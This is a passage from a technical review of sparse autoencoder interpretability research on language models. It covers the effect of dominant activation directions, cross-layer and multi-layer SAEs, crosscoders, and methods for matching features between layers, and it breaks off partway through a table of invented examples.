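Delisle and Tan show how a dominant direction affects an SAE at the layer it was trained on. They trained top-k SAEs (k = 64) on five million tokens of Wikipedia text at the middle layers of ten models, usually with five random seeds per model. They ranked the latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared between two seeds if the other seed's SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's decoder direction.

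In Pythia-1.4B, the SAEs shared 63% of all their latents but only 6% of the 50 most important, although one would expect the most important latents to be the most reproducible. Most of the other models with a strongly dominant direction showed the same reversal.

The explanation is that a top-k SAE can rebuild a single direction in endlessly many ways. Suppose the activation is 10 along the direction $v$, and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. One latent that points along $v$ could reconstruct the activation by itself. Two latents at 60 degrees to $v$, one leaning towards $u$ and the other away from it, can do so as well if each has a value of 10:

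$$10\,(0.5\,v + 0.87\,u) + 10\,(0.5\,v - 0.87\,u) = 10\,v.$$

Since top-k training doesn't penalise large values, the two solutions are equally good, and each seed arrives at a different one. Deleting one of the two latents leaves an error of 8.7 along $u$ that is unrelated to the input. This damage comes from breaking a cancellation, but it makes the latent look very important. Consistent with this, deleting only the sideways part of the top 50 latents caused 88 to 100% of the full damage in four of the models.

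These latents also take up places in the top k. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction, which left hardly any places for latents that represent only content. The competition in the two-latent example therefore also occurs in a real SAE, at the layer it was trained on.

To remove the problem, Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant component from the activations, trained the SAE on the remainder and added the component back to its output. This "bypass" raised the sharing of the top 50 latents in Pythia-1.4B from 6% to 92%. Excluding aligned latents from the ranking, without changing the SAE, raised it to 90%. They also tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, by changing the values of five of the top 50 latents. In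 Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking. It worked 32% of the time when aligned latents were excluded, so the dictionary already contained useful latents that the original ranking had missed.

The size of the problem depends on depth. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction held 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last layer. Without a bypass, the SAEs shared 14% of their top 50 latents at layer 3, 8% at layer 12 and 96% at layer 23. With the bypass, they shared 68%, 92% and 92%. Someone who compared the important latents across depths without the bypass could easily and wrongly conclude that the model's representations become well defined only near the output.

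Reconstruction scores can mislead in a similar way. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen3-8B. The SAEs' developers had left out activations with extreme norms during training. The table gives the explained variance on all tokens and after removing the roughly 0.8% with the largest norms.

| Layer | All tokens | Without the largest 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.02 | 0.76 |
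| 18 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Each layer has its own SAE here, so the rise from −0.02 to 0.93 can't mean that any latent becomes readable again. It comes from a few tokens. An SAE trained on the first layers is in a similar position when run on the middle layers, because its training data didn't include massive activations either.

The outcome is sometimes less extreme. Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs without the tokens with the largest norms, then tested them on all tokens. Explained variance fell from almost 1 to −2.5 in GPT-2, but only from 0.99 to 0.92 in Pythia-1.4B. On ordinary tokens, these SAEs did as well as the standard ones. So massive activations on other tokens can't by themselves explain a bad reconstruction at the final token of a question, because the final token would have to carry the offset too.

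### The crosscoder tests

Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two sets of activations. They used four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B and three seeds, and ranked the features by how much the reconstruction worsened without them. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that the seeds shared.

| Pair | Standard | Dominant component bypassed | Random direction bypassed |
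|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 and an identical copy | 2.7 | 91.3 | 3.3 |
| Layer 12 and a copy with the dominant component doubled | 3.7 | 83.0 | 1.3 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7 | 93.0 | 3.3 |
| Layer 12 halfway through training and at the end | 2.7 | 93.0 | 1.3 |

The distance between layers 12 and 16 is not the cause of their low agreement, since identical copies with no distance between them give the same 2.7%. The standard result alone could not have excluded that explanation. Removing a random direction doesn't help, so it matters which component is removed.

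The pair with the doubled component is close to the offset example, because the two copies differ only along the dominant direction. The standard crosscoder failed to explain 45% of the remaining variance for this pair, compared with 37% for the identical copies. Doubling one component therefore made the rest of the activation harder to reconstruct.

These results concern the top-ranked features. Over the whole dictionary, the seeds shared 73% of the features for layers 12 and 16 without the bypass and 72% with it. Because the test measures agreement between seeds, it doesn't necessarily show that a feature persists from layer 12 to layer 16.

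Whether a feature seems to exist at only one layer can depend on the training objective. With a weak penalty on the sum of the sizes of a feature's two decoder vectors, 7% of the features belonged only to layer 12 and 21% only to layer 16. With the strongest penalty of this kind tested, these fell to 0.02% and 1%. Neither a penalty on the joint size of the two vectors nor top-k training produced any single-layer features.

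### Why the common components may matter

Not everything that many inputs share is noise. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied dense latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, defining them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the subspace of these latents from layer 25's activations and trained a new SAE, it learned hardly any dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations, although they could still describe it poorly.

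Several groups of dense latents have a recognisable function. Some follow a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, mostly before layer 10. Others, in the middle layers, seem to track the current topic, and pushing the activations towards one of them often steered the model's text towards that topic. At layer 25, the last layer, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. Another group there affects the model's confidence in its next word. Removing one such latent changed the model's uncertainty, but much less when the researchers kept the scaling factor of the final normalisation fixed. The model apparently uses the length of the activation to control its confidence.

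The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The subspaces they span form three groups: layers 0 to 4, layers 10 to 22, and the last few layers. This grouping resembles the one in Pythia-12B, but the last group here is very different from the first.

The dominant direction is less well understood. In Gemma 2 2B, a pair of dense latents reconstructs most of it at each layer, but these latents fit none of the functional groups, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain less than half of all dense latents. Predictions still depend on the direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced the dominant component with its average in the middle of Pythia-1.4B, the loss rose from 3.15 to 3.69, while doing the same to a random direction raised it only to 3.16. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose from 2.97 to 3.38. It still rose to 3.27 when they used a separate average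 for each token position, so the component carries some information beyond position in that model.

### Centring, rescaling and bypassing

Each way of correcting for these effects can also remove or add something that matters.

Centring subtracts the test layer's mean and adds the training layer's mean. It works if the offset is the same for every input. If only some tokens have the offset, centring can create a problem. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 in the third coordinate and the others have 0. The mean is 10, so every ordinary token ends up at −10, and neither latent in the two-latent example still has a positive score on A or B. A researcher who tests final tokens should therefore compute the mean from final tokens.

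Centring can also make a feature seem to persist. If all the test questions are in French, the vector for French is part of the mean. Substituting the training layer's mean then restores the early version of that vector at every depth, even where the model has removed it. Computing both means from a mixture of languages would largely avoid this.

Rescaling gives the activations the same length at each layer, which helps if the encoder's biases suit only the training layer's scale. But when one coordinate dominates the length, dividing by the length mostly shrinks the other coordinates. The history question (1, 0, 10) becomes roughly (0.1, 0, 1), so its subject signal is a tenth of what it was and the offset is still ten times as large as the signal. In the crosscoder test on layers 12 and 16, sharing remained at 3.3% when each layer had its own scale. Rescaling also discards the length, which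 the model may use to control its confidence.

Bypassing deals with the dominant direction most thoroughly, and for some content it loses almost no information. Simple classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topic were 83.9% accurate on Pythia-1.4B's activations with or without the dominant component. However, the largest component isn't an artefact at every depth. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it accounts for only 11% of the variance and might well represent something about the text or the next word.

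A bypass could produce the pattern it is meant to rule out. If a researcher removes each layer's own largest component, the removed direction changes with depth. A feature that lies along that direction only in the middle layers would be present early, absent in the middle and present again at the end. The researcher could detect this by removing the same direction at every layer for comparison, or by measuring how much of the latent's decoder direction the bypass removes at each depth.

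## Reading several layers with one autoencoder

Centring and bypassing change the activations before the SAE encodes them. Two studies that run one dictionary on many layers instead leave the activations unchanged and record more than whether a latent fired, which can also help show why it fell silent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* examines the scores of silent latents, mainly in Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on every layer of several Pythia models and recorded the layers at which each latent fired for each token.

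### How adjectives silence latents

The Gemma experiment starts at one layer. The researchers listed the latents that fired on a noun in a fixed sentence, such as "shovel" in "This is a shovel." They then added up to five adjectives before the noun, one at a time, and made a new list after each. They did this for 200 sequences. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one would expect the latents for "shovel" to keep firing and a few for "yellow" to start.

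Let $F_\ell(k)$ be the set of latents that fire on the noun at layer $\ell$ when $k$ adjectives precede it. The share of the original latents that the adjectives silence is

$$R_\ell(k) = \frac{|F_\ell(0) \setminus F_\ell(k)|}{|F_\ell(0)|}.$$

This share was typically between 20 and 60%. It rose with depth, and in the deeper layers a single adjective turned off about half of the latents. Further adjectives turned off more, but the first usually had the largest effect.

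Top-k competition can't explain the losses in Gemma. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent's score to zero unless the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$ learned for that latent. If the "shovel" latent stops firing, its own score must have dropped to $\theta$ or below.

SAEs don't necessarily lose latents when features combine, either. The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known directions. When two known features were present together, the latents that fired were mostly those that fired for each feature alone. The overlap scores were usually between 0.8 and 1, although SAEs with too few latents did worse.

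One possible cause in the real models is interference. The directions of different latents overlap, so whatever the model adds for "yellow" can lower the score of a "shovel" latent. To test this, the researchers added random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation, scaled to match its length. In the Gemma models, this stopped a comparable share of latents from firing in some early and middle layers, but it didn't reproduce the rise in that share with depth. Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific latent, say for garden tools of a certain colour, fires in place of a general one. The Gemma SAEs have a training objective that should reduce absorption, yet they lost latents at rates similar to those of other SAEs. The researchers conclude that neither cause is sufficient to explain the loss.

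If adding one harmless adjective can stop half of the latents at a fixed layer from activating, then a latent's failure to activate at another layer is weak evidence that the model no longer represents the property.

### Searching the earlier layers

The researchers then asked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the same computation. For each latent that became inactive at layer $\ell$, they ran that layer's SAE on layers 0 to $\ell$, with the adjective still in the sentence. This cross-layer test goes in the opposite direction from the main Pythia-12B result, since the training layer comes after most of the test layers.

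In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in early layers had fired before. The share that had fired before rose to roughly 60% in the middle layers and fell again in later ones. Searching only the noun's position hardly changed this share, so most of these latents had fired on the noun itself and not just on an adjective.

A latent lost in a deep layer has had more earlier layers in which to fire. If it had an independent 5% chance at each one, its chance of firing at least once would be 14% with three earlier layers, 37% with nine and 54% with fifteen. Some of the rise towards the middle is therefore expected, as the paper acknowledges. The later decline is more informative because it occurs while the number of opportunities keeps growing. The paper suggests that later stages of the computation may use a greater variety of latents. Another possible explanation is that late-layer SAEs work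 badly on early activations.

The paper reports no comparable rate for randomly chosen latents or for latents that survived the adjective, so it is hard to say how far 60% exceeds chance. The figure could also be too low. For example, a latent with a threshold of 4 might have a score of 5 at its training layer. If the activation at an earlier layer points in the same direction but is half as long, the score is about 2.5 (ignoring biases), and the search misses the feature.

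According to the paper, the model may still be using many of the lost latents, and the SAE may miss them because it is applied at only one point in the residual stream. The search supports only the narrower claim that these latents fired earlier on the same input, and doesn't show that anything in the model still depends on them at layer $\ell$. To find a latent that returned, the researchers would have had to continue the search past layer $\ell$ and check whether the latent fired on the noun again.

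The researchers acknowledge that the search also leaves many losses unexplained. Even in the middle layers, about 40% of the lost latents had not fired at any earlier layer. The model may never have computed those features for "yellow shovel", in which case they did not disappear between layers.

### What the score of a silent latent adds

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and scores 2.1 on "shovel". On "yellow shovel" its score might be 1.9, 0 or −6. The latent would not fire in any of these cases, so a record of firings would not distinguish them. At 1.9, the score has hardly changed. At 0, the latent's signal has gone, at least from the direction that the encoder measures. At −6, the activation points away from that direction, which could mean that some block is suppressing the feature.

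The researchers classed a lost latent's score as near zero if it lay between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, and as negative if it lay below $-\theta$. Among the latents that had fired earlier, around 80% were near zero on the noun at the layer where they stopped firing, and few were negative. The results were more mixed over all tokens of the phrase, with only 10 to 20% of these latents negative throughout and a larger share staying near zero.

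Most of the latents that had never fired earlier fitted neither pattern. Their scores were near zero at some layers or positions and negative at others, and never passed the threshold.

The researchers take the result on the noun to mean that the model removes these latents without pushing them into the negative range. But their near-zero group covers scores of 1.9 as well as 0, so it also includes latents that barely missed the threshold. Dividing each score by the score on the bare noun would separate those latents from the ones the model removed.

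Even a score of zero can't show whether the model removed the feature or moved it to another direction. Measuring the score at each block would show where it drops, and searching for the feature along other directions would show whether the model still has it.

The same measurements on other models gave varied results.

| Model | Lost latents that had fired at an earlier layer | Their scores on the noun |
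|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | About 60% in middle layers, fewer at both ends | About 80% near zero, few negative |
| Larger Gemma 3 models | Mostly 50–80% at the peak in the middle, often rising again near the end | Mostly near zero, few negative |
| GPT-2 small | Similar to the larger Gemma 3 models | No clear pattern |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 40% at all depths | Near zero far more often than negative |
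| Mistral-7B | About 80% at the few layers tested | Almost all negative |

The type of SAE may account for part of the difference in Mistral-7B. Its SAE uses an ordinary ReLU without learned thresholds, so the researchers counted a score as near zero if it was within 0.1 of zero. The score includes the encoder's bias, so a latent with a bias of −2 scores −2 on an activation unrelated to its direction. It would count as negative even though the model isn't suppressing anything.

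### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all layers, so there was no distinction between training and test layers. Their main SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, and k was 32. Each token's activations at each layer were a separate training example, so nothing in the training linked a token's activations across layers.

The researchers expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward. Neighbouring layers did have similar activations, and more so in larger models. Yet for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens.

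An average over tokens hides this. The table shows the values of an invented latent in a four-layer model.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Token C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Token D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The latent doesn't persist or return for any of the four tokens, but its average is 2 at every layer, as it would be for a latent with a value of 2 at every layer for every token. If the sample contained only tokens A and D, the averages would be 4, 0, 0 and 4, and the latent would seem to become inactive and then return.

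To measure the difference, Lawson and colleagues treated the values of latent $j$ on token $t$ as a probability distribution over layers:

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

Here $x_{t,\ell}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at a single layer, and it grows as the firing spreads out. They then compared the variance for single tokens with the variance for the same latent over many tokens:

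$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}.$$

The latent in the table has a variance of 1.25 over all four tokens together and 0 for each token alone, so its ratio is 0. The latent with a constant value of 2 has a variance of 1.25 in both cases, so its ratio is 1.

Over 10 million tokens, the ratio was on the order of 1 to 10%. The authors summarise this as a difference of about two orders of magnitude, which corresponds to the lower end of the range. The spread over many tokens was large, at 54 to 88% of the variance for all latents together, and it mostly increased with model size.

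### How much return the variance leaves room for

A ratio of a few per cent is compatible with latents that fire at short runs of neighbouring layers, as well as with latents that fire at exactly one. In a model with 12 layers, a latent that fires equally at all of them has a variance of (12² − 1)/12, or 11.9. Firing equally at two neighbouring layers gives 0.25, which is 2% of that, and firing equally at four gives 1.25, or about 10%.

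They allow far fewer latents to fire at both ends of the network. A latent that fires equally at layers 1 and 12, and nowhere else, has a variance of 5.5², or 30.25, for that token. If the ratio is 10% and the latents overall are spread evenly over the layers, the average variance for a single token is at most about 1.2. At most about 4% of cases could then follow this pattern, even if all other latents fired at only one layer. With a ratio of 1%, the limit is 0.4%.

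The limit is looser when a latent fires unevenly across layers. If the latent is nine times as strong at layer 1 as at layer 12, the variance is 10.9, and up to 11% of the cases could fit. The calculation also weights all latents equally, so a small group of them could return regularly without affecting the result much.

The limit applies to latents, and a feature could return even if no latent does. The SAE for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents to cover six layers, which may be enough for different latents to represent the same property at different depths. If a feature's direction rotates slightly at every block, each of these latents would be active at only a few layers even though the feature persists.

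Lawson and colleagues looked for duplicates of this kind by comparing the decoder directions of all latents with each other. Very similar pairs were rarer than in an artificial set of directions that contained noisy copies. Near-identical copies are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out directions that rotate more between layers. Top-k competition could also make a latent inactive sooner, because only 32 latents can be active at each layer.

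The size of the dictionary makes the results harder to interpret. With more latents, the variance over many tokens increased, which suggests that each latent covered more layers, but a simple count of active layers decreased. A layer counted as active if the latent fired there on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. In the SAE for Pythia-70M, the average latent fires at each layer on 32/32,768 of the tokens, or about 9,800, just under the cut-off. Doubling the number of latents halves that average. The count could therefore fall even if latents stayed active at just as many layers, and the authors note that it depends strongly on the cut-off.

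### The tuned-lens control

If latents are short-lived because directions change between layers, translating all layers into a common set of directions should make them last longer. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. For each layer, it learns a map

$$x' = x + W_\ell x + b_\ell$$

that turns the activation into one from which the model's output step can make a prediction close to its final one. The researchers applied these maps before the encoder and reversed them after the decoder.

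The latents didn't become clearly longer-lived, though plots of their activity showed a modest increase in firing at several layers. The variance over many tokens fell to between 37 and 41% of the total, and the ratio for single tokens rose. Part of that rise could be arithmetic, because the ratio divides by the variance over many tokens. If that variance falls from 70 to 40% of the total and the variance for single tokens doesn't change, the ratio increases by a factor of 1.75.

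This is evidence against a simple change of directions as the main cause, but it is limited because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output. A feature used only in the middle layers, such as a marker that helps identify the subject of a sentence, may have little effect on those predictions, so the training doesn't require the maps to align it across layers.

The maps also lowered the SAEs' unexplained variance, measured on the translated activations, from 9.7% to 3.0% in Pythia-70M and from 8.1% to 7.3% in Pythia-410M. With the maps, replacing the original activations with reconstructions did half as much damage to next-token prediction in Pythia-70M as it did without them, but twice as much in Pythia-410M.

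### Reconstruction error at other layers

Lawson and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs on single layers of Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M and ran each on the other layers. Every SAE worked best at its own training layer. The multi-layer SAE's error was similar to the single-layer SAE's at each depth and more consistent across depths. In Pythia-410M, the errors changed sharply between the SAE trained on layer 4 and the one trained on layer 5. The cause is unclear, but one possible cause is the large shared offsets that emerge at about this depth in Pythia-160M.

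These comparisons leave out the last layer, on the grounds that its activations represent the model's prediction and have a different structure. The Pythia-12B study reported the clearest return of features at that layer, so the errors are not evidence for or against that result.

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. They replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstruction from another layer's SAE and measured the model's prediction loss. Their score is

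$$\text{CES} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

where the three terms are the losses with the activations set to zero, with the reconstruction and with the original activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

The SAEs transferred partially to neighbouring layers, and they worked better on the layer before their own than on the layer after it. This fits the picture of the residual stream as a running sum. An SAE trained on activations after block 6 has to represent much of what was already there after block 5, while an SAE trained on activations after block 5 was not trained on what block 6 adds.

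If many features returned at once, the score in such a test could fall with distance and then recover. Ghilardi and colleagues tested every pair of layers and describe no such recovery. However, the score depends on the whole activation, so it isn't sensitive enough to rule out the return of a few features. For example, the latents for one school subject could return without noticeably changing the score.

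### Fine-tuning and sharing between neighbouring layers

Ghilardi and colleagues then continued training each SAE on a neighbouring layer. After 100 million tokens, a tenth of the usual amount, most had closed at least 80% of the gap between the untuned SAE and one trained from scratch. Some did better than the SAE trained from scratch.

The exceptions were the transfers between layers 5 and 6, which closed only 38 to 44% of the gap. That gap was tiny to begin with, since in both directions the neighbour's SAE worked almost as well as the layer's own before any fine-tuning. These two layers are therefore nearly interchangeable for reconstruction.

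Fine-tuned SAEs are poor evidence that features persist across layers. Many latents kept their meaning during fine-tuning. For example, latent 949 of the layer 8 SAE had similar top activations in the versions for layers 7 and 9. The same feature may well exist at all three layers, but the three SAEs started from the same weights, so training may simply have left this latent in place. Ghilardi and colleagues warn that copied latents may prevent a fine-tuned SAE from finding features specific to its new layer. Showing that the latent reflects the model rather than the shared starting weights would require finding it again in SAEs trained independently at each layer.

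Much of the same team later replaced fine-tuning with a simpler approach. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) sorted the layers of three Pythia models into groups with similar activations and trained one SAE per group from scratch. They compared this with groups of equal size and with a smaller SAE for each layer, both of which need as much computation as their method. In each cell, the first figure is the unexplained variance and the second is the relative increase in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

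| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar layers | 10.8%, 6.0% | 13.8%, 5.9% | 18.2%, 6.4% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 11.4%, 5.4% | 14.5%, 6.0% | 18.9%, 6.6% |
| Smaller SAE for each layer | 11.5%, 7.4% | 14.6%, 7.1% | 18.8%, 8.1% |

Layers can share a dictionary with little loss of quality as long as they are close together. Evenly spaced groups did nearly as well as groups chosen by similarity, and had the smaller loss increase in Pythia-160M. Similarity was defined by the angle between activations, which a large shared offset can distort. As in the comparison by Lawson and colleagues, the groups leave out the last layer. It had a distinct pattern of errors and needed its own SAE.

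These figures come from the revised version of *Group-SAE*, which supersedes the first version on layer groups. Such savings matter less for some models because public collections of SAEs already exist. The Gemma 3 models in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, all have public SAEs for every layer.

Crosscoders, a later alternative to the multi-layer SAE, give each token one set of latent values for all layers. Lawson and colleagues had started with a similar design but dropped it because they couldn't use it to plot the layers at which a latent is active. Their multi-layer SAE is still the more direct tool for checking whether a latent returns on a particular token.

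## Matching features between autoencoders trained on different layers

An SAE trained on one layer can fail on other layers simply because its encoder doesn't suit their activations. Training a separate SAE on every layer avoids this problem, but training puts the latents in an arbitrary order, so latent 300 at layer 5 has no particular relation to latent 300 at layer 6. To follow a feature through the network, researchers have to match latents across layers by comparing either their decoder directions or the tokens on which they fire.

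### Comparing decoder directions

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, $\cos(d_i^A, d_j^B)$. It requires only the weights of the two SAEs and no text, but it misses a feature whose direction has changed between layers.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat the comparison as an assignment problem. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every latent at layer $A$ with exactly one latent at layer $B$ and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance:

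$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \|d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B\|^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_{\pi} \sum_i d_i^A \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^B.$$

The two forms are equivalent because reordering the latents doesn't change their lengths. The full method also uses the encoder weights, although the decoder weights alone did about as well.

The study uses JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, whose latents have thresholds $\theta$ that grow with depth as the activations get longer. Balagansky and colleagues "fold" these thresholds into the weights by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by its threshold and dividing its encoder weights by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Directions $u$ with thresholds 2 and 6 become $2u$ and $6u$, so pairs of latents with high thresholds count for more in the sum. Folding improved the matches, as judged by a language model that compared written descriptions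 of the paired latents.

A one-to-one assignment pairs every latent, even one with no counterpart. If two layers have three latents each and share only two directions, the leftover latent in each layer is paired with the other, however different they are. Between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma, the pairs with the largest distances did not have similar meanings. Balagansky and colleagues did not set a distance cut-off for calculating the share of features that survive, and the typical distance varies between pairs of layers.

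In the study, the language model rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning before layer 10, and more after it. From starting points at layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of the descriptions declined gradually and lasted for about five layers. The study is cited as evidence that features barely change, which is a stronger claim than these results support. For example, *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) cites it for features that keep nearly the same direction across many consecutive layers.

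Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activations at one layer, reordered the latents according to the matching and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. Beyond layer 10, this worsened the model's predictions only slightly. However, passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching worked at least as well. The loss is therefore small mainly because neighbouring layers have similar activations, and it is little evidence that individual features are paired correctly.

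### Comparing the tokens on which latents fire

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, briefly tried the cosine similarity of decoder directions, found the early results unpromising and compared firing instead. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and through a set of SAEs with 24,576 latents at each of its 12 layers. Let $z_u$ and $z_d$ be the values of an upstream latent and a latent at the next layer, and let $U$ and $D$ be the sets of tokens on which they fire. The four measures are

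$$\text{Pearson} = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_u, z_d)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_d}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup D|},$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}.$$

For the last three, a latent counts as firing only when it reaches 20% of its maximum value.

The measures differ most when a feature splits. Suppose a latent for "evidence" fires equally strongly on 100 tokens, half in court reports and half in scientific articles, and the next layer's SAE has a separate latent for each half. The old latent has a Jaccard similarity and a sufficiency of 0.5 with each new one, a Pearson correlation of about 0.71 and a necessity of 1. The necessity of 1 means that the new latents never fire without the old one, but neither would count as a match under a strict Pearson threshold. Balcells and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, where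 a layer 2 latent responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related layer 4 latent responds only to evidence in court.

They counted a latent as passed through if its Pearson correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. By this criterion, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features that the model later drops.

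An experimenter searched for the threshold by reading GPT-3.5's descriptions of random pairs of latents and judging whether the two had equivalent meanings. The descriptions are often wrong. One latent responded to "pad" and "pads", but its description said it responded to words for padding or cushioning. Its match at the next layer, with a correlation of 0.99, had a description about flat objects. Errors like this make equivalent latents look different, which raises the threshold and reduces the number of survivors.

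Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the lost features were still in the stream but missing from the next SAE. They measured how much of the next SAE's reconstruction error lay along the lost latent's decoder direction. If the SAE had missed the feature, the error along that direction should have grown with the latent's earlier value, but they found no sign of this. The check can't detect a feature that has moved to another direction, or one that several latents of the next SAE rebuild together, since neither leaves an error along the old direction. Splitting and merging are also the explanations the researchers suggest.

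### Why the survival rates differ

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a much lower match rate in Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's genes, ranked by activity, as input instead of words. Kendiukhov trained top-k SAEs on all 18 layers. Only 2–3% of the latents at any layer had a match at the next one, and no latent from layer 0 had a match beyond layer 11.

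| | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 small | Geneformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer | About 16,000 | 24,576 | 4,608 |
| Latents per dimension of the stream | 7 | 32 | 4 |
| Condition for a match | Best one-to-one pairing | Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 | Decoder cosine above 0.7 |
| Result | Similar descriptions for about five layers after layer 10 | More than half appear or disappear at each layer, 80% in later ones | 2–3% matched at the next layer |

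The choice of measure clearly matters, because Kendiukhov applied two measures to the same SAEs. The second was pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the share of positions at which both latents fire. Between 97.4 and 99.8% of the latents had at least one partner five or six layers later with a PMI above 3, which means that the two fired together more than eight times as often as expected by chance.

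That condition is easy to meet. With 32 of 4,608 latents active, an average latent fires at 0.7% of positions, so an average partner needs to fire at only about 6% of the positions where the first latent does. A high PMI also doesn't show that two latents represent the same feature. The best partners had a mean PMI of 6.6 to 6.8, but an average latent has a PMI of 7.2 with any latent that fires only where it does, even one that fires at just 1% of those positions. PMI therefore detects related latents, including rare special cases of a feature, so nearly every latent can have a related successor even if almost none keep their direction, which is what decoder cosine measures.

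The effect of the thresholds is harder to estimate. In GPT-2, a latent described as responding to long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a next-layer latent for phone numbers. The two are classed as unrelated at the 0.95 threshold, but at 0.8 one would be classed as the continuation of the other. In Geneformer, random directions typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 would also be far above chance. Kendiukhov gives no counts for thresholds below 0.7.

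Differences in sparsity may explain some of the failures in Gemma's early layers. The SAEs for layers 0 to 4 average 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 active latents. When 141 latents are active at one layer and 59 at the next, most of the 141 can't have an active partner. Balagansky and colleagues obtained better reconstructions across layers with a set of SAEs whose sparsity varied less. However, the original SAEs average between 68 and 77 active latents from layer 5 to layer 10, where the language model still rated almost no pairs as the same. The researchers also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

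A larger dictionary can divide a feature among more latents, so fewer latents would pass a strict test. But Geneformer's SAEs have the smallest dictionaries in the table and the fewest matches, so size alone can't explain the order of the results. None of the three studies isolated the effect of dictionary size.

The studies also don't show how much the type of model matters, since none of them applied the same measure to both a language model and a biology model. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) did run SAE Match on two language models. A language model judged 56% of the matches between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 to be similar, but only 17% of those between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma. However, the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, while the Gemma SAEs read MLP outputs. An MLP's output is only what one block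 adds, and nothing passes directly from it to the next MLP's output, so SAEs trained on MLP outputs should have fewer matches in any model.

### The blind spot of adjacent pairs

Researchers who compare only neighbouring layers would miss a feature's return, even with a perfect measure. The table shows three invented cases in a five-layer model with a separate SAE at each layer. The numbers are the tokens on which the relevant latents fire.

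| Layer | Return | Replacement | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
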